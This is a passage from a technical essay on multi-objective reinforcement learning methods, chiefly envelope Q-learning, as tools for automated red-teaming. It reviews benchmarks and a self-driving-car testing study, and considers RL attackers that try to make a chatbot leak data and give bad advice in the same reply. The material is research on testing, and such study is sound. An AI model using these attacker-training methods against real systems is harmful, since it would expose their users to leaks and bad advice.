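If **P** is the rewards earned so far and **r** is the new reward, this is *u*(**P** + **r**) − *u*(**P**). These differences add up to the score of the whole episode, so ordinary single-objective reinforcement learning can maximise it. If the score is 1 for a conversation with both violations and 0 otherwise, a leak in the second turn earns 0, and bad advice in the fifth turn then earns 1. An attacker that reads the whole conversation can in principle already tell whether the leak has happened, so the enlarged state may be less of a burden here than in other applications.

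### What randomising can and cannot repair

If policies can be randomized, the set of achievable average scores has no dents. Suppose the tester uses policy **a** with probability *p* and policy **b** otherwise. The average scores are then *p***V**ᵃ + (1 − *p*)**V**ᵇ, so every point on the line segment between two achievable points is also achievable. Qiu and colleagues prove that the achievable averages form a convex polytope, which has flat sides. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows, for a related class of problems, that each corner of this shape corresponds to a deterministic policy. With *K* objectives, a mixture of at most *K* such policies can reach the optimum for any preference under which improvement on one objective is always welcome.

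Roijers and colleagues conclude that the full Pareto front is needed only if preferences are non-linear and randomising is forbidden. Otherwise the convex coverage set is sufficient, because mixtures of its members do at least as well as the strategies it omits. In the earlier example with five strategies, the one in the dent scored (0.3, 0.7). Using the strategy that scored (0.7, 0.6) in a third of tests and the one that scored (0.1, 0.9) in the rest gives a better average, (0.3, 0.8). Roijers and colleagues note that randomising a patient's treatment may be unethical, but a tester has no such reason to avoid randomising. A bank that counts only average violations per criterion therefore loses nothing by leaving out strategies in dents.

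Joint failures are different. The joint failure rate of a mixture is itself an average:

*J* = *pJ*ᴬ + (1 − *p*)*J*ᴮ ≤ max(*J*ᴬ, *J*ᴮ)

Mixing A and B changes how often the tester uses each, but it cannot put a leak from one test and bad advice from another into the same reply. If the joint rate is added as a third coordinate, the convexity theorem still holds, but C is no longer in a dent because no mixture of A and B comes near 0.45 on that coordinate. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* (Van Moffaert and Nowé, 2014) makes the same point about medicine. Giving some patients a very effective drug with severe side effects and others a mild drug that does little may look good on average but be unacceptable for every patient.

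A smaller weakness of weighted sums is that no weight vector makes the even mixture of A and B the sole best choice. With equal weights, A, B and every mixture of them tie at 0.5, and with any other weights either A or B alone scores highest. The tester therefore has to choose the proportions separately. Qiu and colleagues count this lack of control as a reason to look beyond weighted sums.

### Chebyshev scalarisation

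Their preferred alternative, Chebyshev (or Tchebycheff) scalarisation, rates a policy by its worst weighted shortfall from an ideal point **z**, and picks the policy for which this is smallest:

minimise maxᵢ *w*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ − *V*ᵢ)

Each *z*ᵢ is the best achievable score on criterion *i*, usually plus a small constant. Ignoring the constant, the ideal point for A, B and C is (0.9, 0.9). With equal weights, the worst shortfall is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for both A and B, and 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225 for C, so C wins. Qiu and colleagues prove that suitable positive weights can select any policy on the Pareto front, including those in dents. Some weights may also produce ties with dominated policies. The version in Roijers and colleagues' survey prevents this by adding a tiny multiple of the weighted sum of shortfalls.

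However, this formula picks C because its averages are balanced, not because its violations occur in the same replies. A policy with the same averages and no joint failures would do equally well, and the even mixture of A and B would do better, with a worst shortfall of 0.2. Suppose the formula is instead applied to each reply separately, with scores of 0 or 1 and an ideal of (1, 1). A reply with both violations then has a shortfall of 0 and every other reply has a shortfall of 0.5, so minimising the average shortfall is the same as maximising the joint failure rate.

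Experiments in small games give some evidence that the Chebyshev formula reaches trade-offs that a weighted sum misses. In *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé compared the two on Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine trades travel time against the value of the treasure it collects. The game has ten undominated routes, and all but the two extremes lie in a dent. With the weights varied in steps of 0.1, the weighted sum found two of the ten routes and the Chebyshev formula found eight. They also used 64 weight vectors on a harder task with three objectives, where a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley. Of 470 known undominated policies, the weighted sum found 25 and the Chebyshev formula 38. In Deep Sea Treasure, the submarine almost never collected a treasure worth 24, which lay one move short of one worth 50. Van Moffaert and her colleagues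 attribute this to the coarse spacing of the weights.

This scoring method can reach more failures than a weighted sum, but its scores no longer add up over time. Roijers and colleagues give an example with the ideal point (3, 3), equal weights and two successive rewards, (0, 3) and (3, 0). The rewards total (3, 3), which matches the ideal point and scores 0, but scoring each reward separately and adding the scores gives −3.03. Q-learning relies on scores adding up, so its convergence proof no longer applies. Van Moffaert and Nowé acknowledge this, although they found that the method often worked acceptably.

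Qiu and colleagues offer algorithms with guarantees. They treat the problem as a two-player game in which one player improves the policy and the other shifts weight towards the criterion with the largest shortfall. The number of episodes needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many. But the bounds also grow with the number of states, which is practically unlimited in open-ended conversations. The algorithms also cover only randomised policies, for which the set of achievable average scores has no dents. Their paper leaves open the question of efficient algorithms for deterministic policies, where the Chebyshev method could reach trade-offs that a weighted sum misses.

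### Pareto Q-learning

Van Moffaert and Nowé dispense with weights altogether. Their method, Pareto Q-learning, stores a whole set of vectors for each state and action, one for every undominated way of continuing:

*Q*ₛₑₜ(*s*, *a*) = **R**(*s*, *a*) ⊕ γ*ND*(*s*, *a*)

**R** is the average immediate reward vector, *ND* is the set of undominated vectors available from the next state, and ⊕ adds **R** to each member of the set. In one of their examples, the immediate reward is (0.2, 0), there is no discounting, and the next state offers (0.9, 0.5), (2.0, 0.4) and (0, 0.6). The set for the current action is therefore (1.1, 0.5), (2.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6). If the user wants (2.2, 0.4), the agent takes this action, subtracts the reward of (0.2, 0), and looks in the next state for the action that offers the remaining (2.0, 0.4).

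On Deep Sea Treasure, the best version of Pareto Q-learning eventually found all ten routes, while a sweep of ten weighted sums again found only the two extremes. Pareto Q-learning learned more slowly at first because it has no weights to direct each run towards a particular part of the front.

The sets of undominated vectors are the main obstacle to using the method on a language model. They can grow exponentially in long tasks, and random outcomes add to the growth because the method has to combine a vector from each possible next state. If a chatbot could give only ten different replies to a message, far fewer than a real one can, and each led to a state with three undominated vectors, the method would have to consider 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations before discarding the dominated ones. Van Moffaert and Nowé also argue only informally that the method converges and give no formal proof.

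Pareto Q-learning doesn't detect joint failures by itself either, because it also compares average vectors. It would keep C in the three-policy example, where neither A nor B dominates it. But it would discard C if it found a policy that averaged (0.5, 0.5) with no joint failures. Such policies can easily arise in long conversations, even without randomness. Roijers and colleagues describe a task with three actions worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) per step. No policy that repeats one action dominates always taking the third, but alternating between the first two does when the discount factor is above 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the discounted totals are about (15.8, 14.2) for alternating and (10, 10) for always taking the third. The designer would again need to add a separate entry for the joint event.

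### The cost of a sweep

If EQL's theoretical advantage over a sweep is cost, its size depends on how many runs the sweep needs. With *n* criteria and weights in steps of 0.1, the number of weight vectors is the number of ways to distribute ten tenths among *n* criteria:

*N* = (*n* + 9)! / (10! (*n* − 1)!)

Liu and colleagues' attacker made 2,400 attempts per run, and the last column shows what a sweep would cost at that rate.

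| Criteria | Weight vectors | With every weight positive | Tests in a full sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 9 | 26,400 |
| 3 | 66 | 36 | 158,400 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 126 | 2.4 million |
| 10 | 92,378 | 1 | 222 million |

With two criteria, a sweep over weights takes little compute, so EQL can save little. With ten, a sweep is infeasible, and *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (2025) rejects exhaustive search over weights as impractical in general. Only one of the 92,378 vectors in the ten-criterion grid, the one with equal weights, gives every criterion a positive weight, so the guarantee of an undominated result doesn't apply to the others. A designer could restore the guarantee by adding a small amount to every weight.

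These figures overstate the work a sensible sweep would need, because most runs would find a policy that another run had already found. In the three-policy example, five of the eleven weight vectors select A, five select B, and one produces a tie. On Deep Sea Treasure, Van Moffaert and colleagues likewise found that seven neighbouring weight vectors all led to one route and the other four to another. An adaptive sweep can skip many of these repeated runs, and it can reuse old tests if the tester stores the full reward vectors. Qiu and colleagues take this reuse furthest, with a method that explores once without any weights and then computes policies for any number of weight vectors without exploring again.

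EQL replaces the separate runs with one, but a single network has to learn every policy in the convex coverage set during that run, so the run will probably need more tests than one fixed-weight run. Experiments are needed to determine whether EQL uses fewer tests in total than a well-designed sweep.

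## Benchmark tests of envelope Q-learning

Yang and colleagues compared EQL with other methods on four tasks, with five training runs per method. The main comparison was with the scalarised method, which also covers many weights with one network. Outperforming that method is evidence for EQL's particular design, but a tester can't infer from it how much EQL would gain over a search with one fixed weight vector. Only the dialogue task included fixed-weight learners.

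### Treasures and fruit

Each method trained for 2,000 episodes on Deep Sea Treasure, the submarine game with ten treasures, and for 5,000 episodes on the fruit tree, which had 64 fruits in the main test.

Yang and colleagues scored both games with the coverage ratio. Let *F* be the set of results that the trained agent obtains under many different weights, and *CCS* the convex coverage set. Then:

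precision = |*F* ∩ *CCS*| / |*F*|

recall = |*F* ∩ *CCS*| / |*CCS*|

coverage ratio = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the agent's results that belong to the set, and recall is the share of the set that the agent found. A score of 1 means that the agent found the whole set and nothing else.

| Method | Deep Sea Treasure | Fruit tree (64 fruits) |
|---|---|---|
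| Linear model with weights as input | 0.639 | 0.197 |
| Outer loop that selects weights | 0.751 | not run |
| Scalarised | 0.989 | 0.914 |
| EQL | 0.994 | 0.987 |

The fruit tree results omit the outer-loop method because its calculations become infeasible with more than three criteria. On Deep Sea Treasure, EQL and the scalarised method are nearly tied, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that its ten solutions are easy to find. The gap is wider on the fruit tree, where EQL found about 62 of the 64 fruits and the scalarised method about 54. These counts come from converting the scores into recall, which is possible because every fruit belongs to the convex coverage set and precision is therefore always 1.

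Both methods did worse on larger trees with the same amount of training:

| Fruits | EQL | Scalarised |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| 64 | 0.987 | 0.914 |
| 128 | 0.800 | 0.683 |

With 128 fruits and 32 sampled weight vectors per update, EQL missed about a third of the fruits. With only four weight vectors per update, the scalarised method had higher coverage than EQL on the largest tree (0.70 against 0.65), so EQL does not always do better.

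Missing some fruits reduced the scalarised agent's weighted sum surprisingly little. On the tree with 64 fruits, it fell short of the best possible sum by 1.6% on average, compared with 0.6% for EQL. Most of the fruits it missed must have had close substitutes among those it found. Someone who just wants a good fruit would hardly notice the difference, but a red-teamer who wants to collect as many different failures as possible would care about the ten missing fruits.

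### What the coverage ratio leaves out

The coverage ratio does not count strategies in concave parts of the Pareto front, and neither game had any. Researchers originally designed Deep Sea Treasure to expose the limits of weighted sums, but Yang and colleagues changed the map to make the front convex. They also scaled the fruit tree's nutrient vectors to the same length, so each fruit is the best choice when the weights are proportional to its nutrients.

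On the original treasure map, the coverage ratio would be misleading. A method that found all ten routes would score 0.33, because the eight on the concave part of the front would count as errors, while a method that found only the two extreme routes would score the maximum of 1.

Many later papers instead use hypervolume, the size of the region that the results dominate, measured from a fixed reference point. Hypervolume counts policies that lie in dents. The three hypothetical policies against the bank's chatbot have average scores of (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.45, 0.45). With (0, 0) as the reference point, the first two have a hypervolume of 0.17, and adding the third raises it to 0.29, whereas the coverage ratio would fall from 1 to 0.8. But like any measure based on average scores, hypervolume can't detect joint failures.

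The coverage ratio would also be hard to compute for a language model, because the tester would need to know the true convex coverage set in advance, and nobody does. Yang and colleagues also counted a result only if it exactly matched a member of the set, which works when the same route always earns the same reward. If a chatbot breaks a criterion half the time, the measured rate will vary between batches of tests, with a typical error of five percentage points in a batch of 100.

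### Dialogue and Super Mario

For the other two tasks, where the best possible results are unknown, Yang and colleagues reported average utility, which is the agent's weighted sum of rewards, averaged over randomly drawn weights.

The dialogue task is the closest of the four to a conversation with a chatbot. The agent runs a restaurant hotline for Cambridge and talks to a simulated caller, with a 15% rate of simulated misunderstandings. It loses a point per turn and gains 20 if it meets the caller's request, so the criteria are brevity and success. Each method was trained on 3,000 dialogues and tested on 5,000 more.

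| Method | Success rate | Turns | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, equal | 88.2% | 8.9 | 2.13 |
| Fixed weights, 0.8 on success | 85.3% | 9.4 | 1.84 |
| Fixed weights, 0.8 on brevity | 87.6% | 7.4 | 2.53 |
| Scalarised | 86.4% | 8.1 | 2.38 |
| EQL | 89.5% | 8.1 | 2.65 |

One fixed-weight learner beat the scalarised method and came close to EQL. The standard deviations are about 0.22, so five runs are too few to distinguish 2.53 from 2.65. The learner with the most weight on success succeeded least often. Yang and colleagues suspect that success alone gives the agent too little guidance, because the agent learns about it only at the end of a dialogue. An attacker with most of its weight on a rare violation could have the same problem.

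A fairer test would treat the three fixed-weight learners as a small sweep and score the best one for each caller. Yang and colleagues did not report this score, but EQL is ahead almost everywhere in their plot of utility against the weight on success. The sweep would therefore probably have scored lower than EQL, despite using three times as many training dialogues.

In Super Mario Bros., the five criteria were distance, time, deaths, coins and defeated enemies. EQL's average utility was 321 (standard deviation 147), and the scalarised method's was 163 (standard deviation 78). Yang and colleagues call EQL's lead significant at the 5% level in both the dialogue task and Mario, but a two-sided t-test on their published figures gives p-values of about 0.09 and 0.07, so the claim seems to depend on a one-sided test. The evidence for EQL's lead on the 64-fruit tree is stronger.

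EQL's lead in Mario also depends on the weights. With half the weight on distance and half on time, EQL scored 601 and the scalarised method 317. With the weight split between coins and enemies, the scores were 233 and 77. But with equal weights on all five criteria, they were 320 and 302, a gap well within the variation between runs. If this pattern carried over to red-teaming, EQL would help most when the weights were uneven, and a bank that weighted all its criteria equally would gain little.

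### Later comparisons

Newer methods have overtaken EQL on most published benchmarks. EQL searches the current network's estimates made for other weights, and *Q-Pensieve* (Hung, Huang and colleagues, 2022) extends this search to several copies of the network saved earlier in training. On a version of Deep Sea Treasure in which the submarine can move in any direction, Q-Pensieve reached a hypervolume of 1,021 and an average utility of 7.3, compared with 702 and 4.6 for EQL.

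This comparison put EQL at a disadvantage, because EQL needs a fixed list of actions and Hung and colleagues had to divide the possible movements into a coarse grid. They report a far larger lead for Q-Pensieve on a simulated hopping robot with three objectives. But the Q-Pensieve scores in that comparison are identical to those they give elsewhere for the two-objective robot, so the three-objective comparison is probably best ignored.

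Hung and colleagues' comparison of Q-Pensieve with a weight sweep is more useful here. They trained 19 fixed-weight agents on simulated robots with two objectives, using 1.5 million steps for each. Q-Pensieve matched or beat the whole collection with 1.5 million steps in total. Some of its results were better on both objectives than those of the fixed-weight agents, which had got stuck on poor policies. To test this explanation, they trained fixed-weight agents for 100,000 steps and then let them use saved networks from a Q-Pensieve run, after which the agents escaped from the poor policies.

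So a shared search can find results that a real sweep misses, even when a perfect sweep would have found them. This is encouraging for EQL, which shares information between weights in a similar way, but Hung and colleagues did not compare EQL with the sweep. The rescued agents also benefited from the experience of a second training run.

Felten and colleagues ran EQL and three newer methods ten times each on Minecart, a task where the goals are to collect two kinds of ore and save fuel. EQL came last. Two of the other methods use the corner-weight search of Alegre and colleagues, and one of these also learns a model of the environment. The third, Pareto Conditioned Networks, learns to predict which actions lead to a requested set of returns. Its designers intended it for tasks without randomness, but it beat EQL on Minecart, where ore yields are random.

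Felten and colleagues published these results as graphs and warn that the results are a proof of concept, not evidence that one algorithm is better than another. They did little tuning, and suggest that EQL overestimates its Q-values and would improve with newer training techniques. When they ran simpler table-based methods on the original treasure map, Pareto Q-learning recovered the whole front and weighted sums did not, which matched earlier findings.

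*GraphAllocBench* (2026) searched for good settings for each method on each problem before running it five times, so poor tuning is a less likely explanation for its results. On one problem, EQL reached a normalised hypervolume of only 0.40, while two newer methods, PD-MORL and Pareto Set Learning, reached 0.96 and 0.98. EQL's scores also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.20. PD-MORL also uses Q-learning and replays old moves under new weights, so neither feature can explain EQL's failure. On another problem, EQL scored 0.89.

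Researchers still use EQL as a baseline. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, includes it in a species conservation task alongside the corner-weight search and Pareto Conditioned Networks. But a red-teamer who wants to cover many weights today has good reason to try a newer method first. For the same reason, a disappointing result with EQL would be weak evidence against multi-objective search in general.

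### Random outcomes and non-linear goals

A language model's output is usually partly random, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. The treasure and fruit games have no such randomness. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) studied tasks where outcomes vary and the goal is not a weighted sum, but it used a simple table-based form of Q-learning with vector rewards rather than EQL.

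The Space Traders task has only two decisions. An agent flies a ship from planet A to planet B and back, and chooses a direct, indirect or teleport route for each leg. Faster routes are more likely to destroy the ship. The goal is to find the fastest policy that succeeds at least 88% of the time. The best of the nine possible policies is to fly out directly and return indirectly. After 20,000 training episodes, the agent had settled on this policy in only one of 20 runs.

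The main reason is that Q-learning makes each decision locally. A direct outward flight succeeds 90% of the time, so the return must succeed at least 97.8% of the time to keep the overall rate above 88%. But once the ship reaches planet B, the agent ignores the risk it took on the way. A direct return meets the 88% threshold by itself and is faster than an indirect one, so the agent chooses it. To keep the whole trip above the threshold, it then has to fly out indirectly, which makes the trip slower than necessary.

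Noise makes this worse. If a small error in the estimates leads the agent to the wrong action, the loss is equally small with a weighted sum, but with a threshold the error can make an unsafe policy look safe and cause a large loss. Ding and colleagues reduced the noise by gradually lowering the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the estimates. Learning became stable, but all 20 runs settled on the same wrong policy.

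They then tried three remedies, all with the falling learning rate:

- A penalty for losing the ship led to the best policy in all 20 runs, but failed when they added one intermediate state to the task.
- An algorithm that also tracked average results across episodes succeeded in all 20 runs, but failed when they moved the time costs from one leg to the other.
- Committing to a complete policy before each episode worked in all but one run across the versions of the task. But the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With three actions, two states allow nine policies and ten states allow 59,049.

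A red-teamer could easily set a goal of this kind. Suppose the bank wants an attacker that obtains a leak in at least 88% of conversations and otherwise uses as few messages as possible. If a risky opening works, a Q-learning attacker would plan the rest of the conversation as if the opening had carried no risk. It could then settle on an attack that is slower than necessary or misses the target rate.

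Ding and colleagues say their findings don't necessarily invalidate methods that assume weighted sums, such as the one in EQL's 2019 paper. A separate reward entry for joint failures also avoids the problem, because its average is the joint failure rate. The problem arises when the goal is a threshold or another non-linear function of average results. For such goals, a method like EQL could give its network the threshold as an input in place of the weights, but Ding and colleagues expect this to fail when outcomes are random. They recommend looking at methods that adjust the whole policy directly, which is already the usual way to train language-model attackers.

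## A direct comparison in driving simulation

The driving study by Wu and colleagues is much closer to red-teaming than the benchmark tasks are, because its agent earns reward by making another system fail rather than by doing something well. The agent tries to make a self-driving car break two requirements in a single drive.

The study has two versions with different conclusions. In the February 2025 version, EQL found dozens of joint failures and the weighted sum found none. In the 2026 revision, which has more requirements and a new reward design, the two methods performed about equally.

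### The set-up

The driving program was Interfuser, which combines images from several cameras with laser distance measurements and passes its plans through a safety controller. It drove a simulated Tesla Model 3 in CARLA, a detailed open-source driving simulator. Wu and colleagues used six roads, of which four are straight with different lane layouts, one has a four-way intersection, and one has a damaged surface.

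The testing agent acts as the attacker. At each step it adds a vehicle or a pedestrian near the car, but it does not control the car itself. In the 2025 version it chose from 36 options, 24 for vehicles and 12 for pedestrians. One option places a vehicle 20 metres behind the car and 3.5 metres to its right, about to change lanes to the left. An episode had six steps, so there were about 2.2 billion possible sequences.

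To keep the tests realistic, added vehicles obey the speed limit and pedestrians stop before they walk into anything, so the agent can't cause a crash just by sending someone into the side of the car. Before each choice, the agent receives 15 numbers that describe the car's position, rotation and motion, but not the vehicles and pedestrians already on the road.

The car had to meet two requirements in the 2025 version: avoid collisions and finish the route in time. The collision reward depends on the time to collision, which is the distance to another object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If the gap is 20 metres and closes at 5 metres per second, the time to collision is 4 seconds. The two rewards for each step are:

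*r*₁ = 1 if the car crashes, and otherwise a scaled version of 1 / (1 + log(*TTC* + 1))

*r*₂ = 1 − the share of the route completed, or 0 if the car has not moved

*TTC* is the time to collision. Both rewards lie between 0 and 1. The exception for a stationary car prevents the agent from scoring well by blocking the road at the start. An episode ends when the car crashes, finishes the route or runs out of time.

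EQL received the two rewards as a vector. The fixed-weight search received their average and learned with deep Q-learning, which is Q-learning with a neural network. Each method trained for 1,200 episodes. Wu and colleagues then froze the networks and ran 100 test episodes per road. They also tested an agent that chose every action at random.

### The 2025 result

The table gives the number of failures in 100 tests on each road.

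| Road | Joint failures: EQL | Fixed weights | Random | Route failures: EQL | Fixed weights | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0 | 1 | 66 | 24 | 33 |
| 2 | 15 | 0 | 4 | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 75 | 54 | 24 |
| 4 | 33 | 0 | 5 | 82 | 99 | 30 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 55 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 68 | 0 | 17 | 296 | 201 | 141 |

EQL found four times as many joint failures as random choice, and 65 of its 68 came from Roads 1, 2 and 4, where its lead over random choice was statistically significant. Random choice found more on Road 3, but the difference was not significant. Wu and colleagues replayed the tests and found that the car drove more cautiously on Roads 3, 5 and 6, which have more complex layouts.

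The number of joint failures, in which a car both crashes and fails its route, depends mostly on the number of crashes, because a car that has crashed seldom reaches its destination. EQL caused 77 crashes in total, 68 of which were also route failures. Random choice caused 19 crashes, 17 of which were also route failures. The paper defines a route failure so that any crash counts as one, which would make every crash a joint failure. The published counts must follow a narrower rule, because on Road 1 EQL caused 25 crashes but only 17 joint failures.

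The experiment mainly tested whether each method could make the car crash. EQL made it crash on some roads, but the fixed-weight search never did in 600 tests.

### Why did the fixed-weight search cause no crashes?

According to Wu and colleagues, the likely reason is that equal weights cannot adjust to the situation, so the agent keeps maximising one objective at the expense of the other. Road 4 fits this explanation, with 99 route failures and no crashes. But EQL does not learn better weights during training either, and the counts on the other roads suggest a different problem.

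On Roads 1, 2, 3 and 6, EQL caused more crashes and more route failures than the fixed-weight search. By these counts, EQL's results dominated, and a dominated policy cannot have the highest weighted sum when both weights are positive. On Road 4, EQL's 34 crashes and 82 route failures total 116, compared with 99 for the fixed-weight search. If the reward had been the number of failures, the fixed-weight search would therefore have missed the best policy for its own weights on every road where EQL found any failures. That would be a failure of training, not evidence of a trade-off that no weighted sum can select.

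The comparison with random choice also suggests that the fixed-weight agent learned to avoid crashes, rather than just learning weakly. The random agent caused all 19 crashes. If both agents had been equally likely to cause each crash, the chance of this result would be about two in a million.

The reward design offers a possible reason. A crash earns the maximum on the collision criterion, but it also ends the episode, and the agent loses whatever it could have earned in the remaining steps. Suppose two steps remain, a near miss earns 0.3 per step on the collision criterion, and slow progress earns 0.6 per step on the route criterion. Ignoring discounting, the totals are:

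| | Crash now | No crash in either step |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 | 2 × (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.9 |
| All weight on collisions | 1.0 | 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 |

With equal weights, the agent earns more if it avoids the crash. It would do best to crash in the very last step, but the 15 numbers it receives do not include the time. With all the weight on collisions, crashing now is better than not crashing. These figures are invented, and Wu and colleagues do not report the total rewards that would show whether the fixed-weight agent succeeded in maximising its reward. But if the explanation is right, a weight sweep would probably have found crashes too, because some of its runs would have put most of the weight on collisions.

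The 2026 revision raised the reward for a crash to 10 on each of the two criteria that measure closeness to other objects, while every other reward is at most 1. With equal weights and one such criterion, a crash is worth 5, as much as five steps with perfect scores on both criteria. The fixed-weight search caused crashes in the revision, and on two roads it caused more than EQL did. Wu and colleagues also changed the available actions, so the larger reward may not fully explain these crashes. Still, the zero crash counts from 2025 seem more like a result of that experiment's design than a limit of weighted sums.

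### The 2026 revision

The revised study's five requirements concern the distance to other objects, the time to collision, route completion, jerk (sudden changes in acceleration, which passengers find uncomfortable) and another safety measure that the paper abbreviates as SD. Wu and colleagues tested all ten pairs on the same six types of road.

The average for joint violations was 0.323 with EQL and 0.272 with fixed weights. The odds ratio was 1.27, where 1 means no difference. Violations were slightly more severe with fixed weights, at 0.568 against 0.543. The number of collisions did not differ significantly overall.

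EQL's clearest lead was in diversity. Wu and colleagues used four measures of diversity, including the number of distinct behaviours and the overall variety of the scenarios, and EQL scored higher on all four on every road. They had too little data to test these differences for significance.

The authors changed their conclusion to match. In 2025 they wrote that multi-objective learning was more effective when a test had to meet several objectives. In 2026 they described the two methods as comparable in effectiveness and recommended EQL when diversity and coverage are the priority. They think fixed weights may be the better choice for exposing severe violations. The 2026 claim for EQL is much weaker, so whether the study supports EQL's superiority at finding joint failures depends on the version cited.

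The type of road made little difference. Wu and colleagues compared the methods on six measures of effectiveness for each of six roads. EQL was ahead in 17 of the 36 comparisons and fixed weights in 18. In the remaining comparison, neither method caused any collisions. EQL did best on the road with the intersection, where it led on five of the six measures, and worst on the damaged road, where it led on one. Fixed weights produced more severe violations of individual requirements on all six roads. The difference was significant on five of them but always small.

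The statistics for joint violations by road are hard to reconcile with the overall average. On three roads the odds ratio was about 2 in EQL's favour, yet none of these differences was significant. With ten pairs and 100 tests per pair, each method would have had 1,000 tests on each road. At that size, an odds ratio of 2 can miss significance only if the two methods together produced fewer than about 40 joint violations, but an average of around 0.3, if it is a share of tests, implies hundreds. Perhaps the authors scaled the averages, or ran the significance test on averages instead of counts. I would not read 0.323 as "32% of tests", and the lack of significance by road is weak evidence that the methods are equal.

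Wu and colleagues also moved the results for random choice out of the revised paper and into their code repository, so readers can't tell from the paper alone whether either method beats random testing on the new tasks. This comparison matters because Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated an earlier driving study and found that reinforcement learning did no better than random test generation.

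### How the result depends on the pair

The results differ widely between pairs, which the overall averages do not show. None of the four pairs that include time to collision gave usable violation results, so the comparison of joint violations covers only six pairs. The table shows which method was ahead in each. The last two columns list only the differences that Wu and colleagues rate as medium or large.

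| Pair | More joint violations | More severe joint violations | More collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and route | EQL | Fixed weights, on route | – |
| Distance and jerk | Fixed weights | Fixed weights, on distance | – |
| Distance and SD | EQL | Fixed weights, on both | – |
| Route and jerk | EQL | – | – |
| Route and SD | EQL | – | EQL |
| Jerk and SD | EQL | EQL, on jerk | EQL |

EQL found more joint violations than fixed weights in five of the six pairs, but none of these differences reached a medium effect size. In all three pairs that include distance, fixed weights found violations that were more severe.

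#### When one requirement hardly moves

In the pairs that included time to collision, neither method had much effect on that requirement, so the task had nearly a single objective. Fixed weights did better on it, producing more jerk violations when jerk was the other requirement and more SD violations when SD was, both with medium effect sizes.

If the reward for time to collision is the same whatever the agent does, the best action is the same under any weights that count jerk at all, so an ideal version of EQL would be at no disadvantage. But a real network learns from noisy estimates, and EQL spends part of its training on weights under which there is little to learn. Suppose two actions differ by 1 point on jerk. With equal weights, their weighted sums differ by 0.5. When EQL draws a weight of 0.9 on time to collision, the sums differ by only 0.1, so an error in the estimates can more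 easily reverse their order.

The same could happen with a chatbot. If the target never reveals personal data, an attacker trained with EQL will still run many of its tests under weights that favour privacy. A tester could avoid some of this waste by first checking which criteria the attacker can affect.

#### When the requirements are unrelated

Wu and colleagues also suggest that fixed weights work better when two objectives are independent. They base this on distance and route completion, whose measured values were uncorrelated. This was the only route pair in which fixed weights produced more route violations than envelope Q-learning, and the violations were more severe.

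A single pair is weak support for a general rule. The contrast with other pairs is also less sharp than it seems, because only two of the ten pairs had correlations described as significant in the discussion of collisions. Distance and jerk, for example, had a positive but non-significant correlation, and fixed weights led for that pair too.

#### When the requirements are strongly related

The largest effects in the revision are on collisions, in the route and SD pair (odds ratio 12.250) and the jerk and SD pair (12.978). If each method had 600 tests per pair, these odds ratios match 56 collisions for EQL against 5 for fixed weights in the first pair, and 59 against 5 in the second. Wu and colleagues note that these are the two pairs with significant correlations. They suggest that EQL can make better use of strong relationships between objectives, especially when one objective concerns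 safety.

This explanation has two weaknesses. First, route completion and jerk had a correlation of −0.480, close in strength to those of the two pairs, but EQL had no comparable lead in collisions for that pair. The authors could reply that neither requirement concerns safety. Second, even then, they formed the hypothesis after seeing the results, and it fits two pairs out of ten.

The second weakness is that the agents had no specific reward for causing a crash in the two pairs where EQL caused so many. Only distance and time to collision carry the reward of 10 for a crash, and neither is in those pairs. The agents may even have had a reason to avoid crashes, because a crash ended the episode and with it the chance to earn more reward. EQL's extra crashes were therefore a by-product of its attempts to slow the car down, make it jerk or raise SD. In the pair of jerk and SD, EQL leaned towards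 jerk, and making a car brake or accelerate violently could well cause more crashes.

Those crashes are still useful to a tester, but they don't show that EQL is better at reaching the goals it is given. In the pairs where a crash did earn the large reward, EQL's lead, if any, was small.

### Other differences between the two methods

EQL and the fixed-weight search differed in more than how they handled the rewards. The comparison's most important gap is that it did not include a weight sweep, since a different fixed weight vector might have matched or beaten EQL. A fine sweep for each road and pair would take a lot of computation in a detailed simulator, but even three runs, with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on one requirement, would have been quite informative.

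The learning methods also differed. EQL used double Q-learning and prioritised replay, which reuses the most informative stored moves more often, while the fixed-weight search used ordinary deep Q-learning. In 2025 the fixed-weight search's code came from DeepCollision, an earlier tool built to make self-driving cars crash, which makes the complete absence of crashes even stranger. Wu and colleagues did use an automated search to tune the settings for their experiments, so they did not neglect the baseline. But a fairer test would give both methods the same learning algorithm and change only the reward.

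It is also unclear how many times they trained each method. They report repeating each execution 100 times, which appears to refer to the 100 test episodes. Those repetitions measure how much the simulator varies with the same trained network, but not how much the result would change if the network were retrained from a new random start. That change can be large in reinforcement learning, and EQL's scores sometimes varied widely between training runs in the benchmark tests.

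Fisher's exact test, which was used for the 2025 counts, treats every test episode as an independent observation. If only one network was trained per method and road, a tiny p-value shows that two particular networks behave differently, but it is little evidence about the two methods. Counting each road as one observation is more cautious. EQL found more joint failures than fixed weights on five roads and tied on one. A sign test on those five gives p = 0.06, and on two of them EQL led by one or two failures.

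#### The weights during testing

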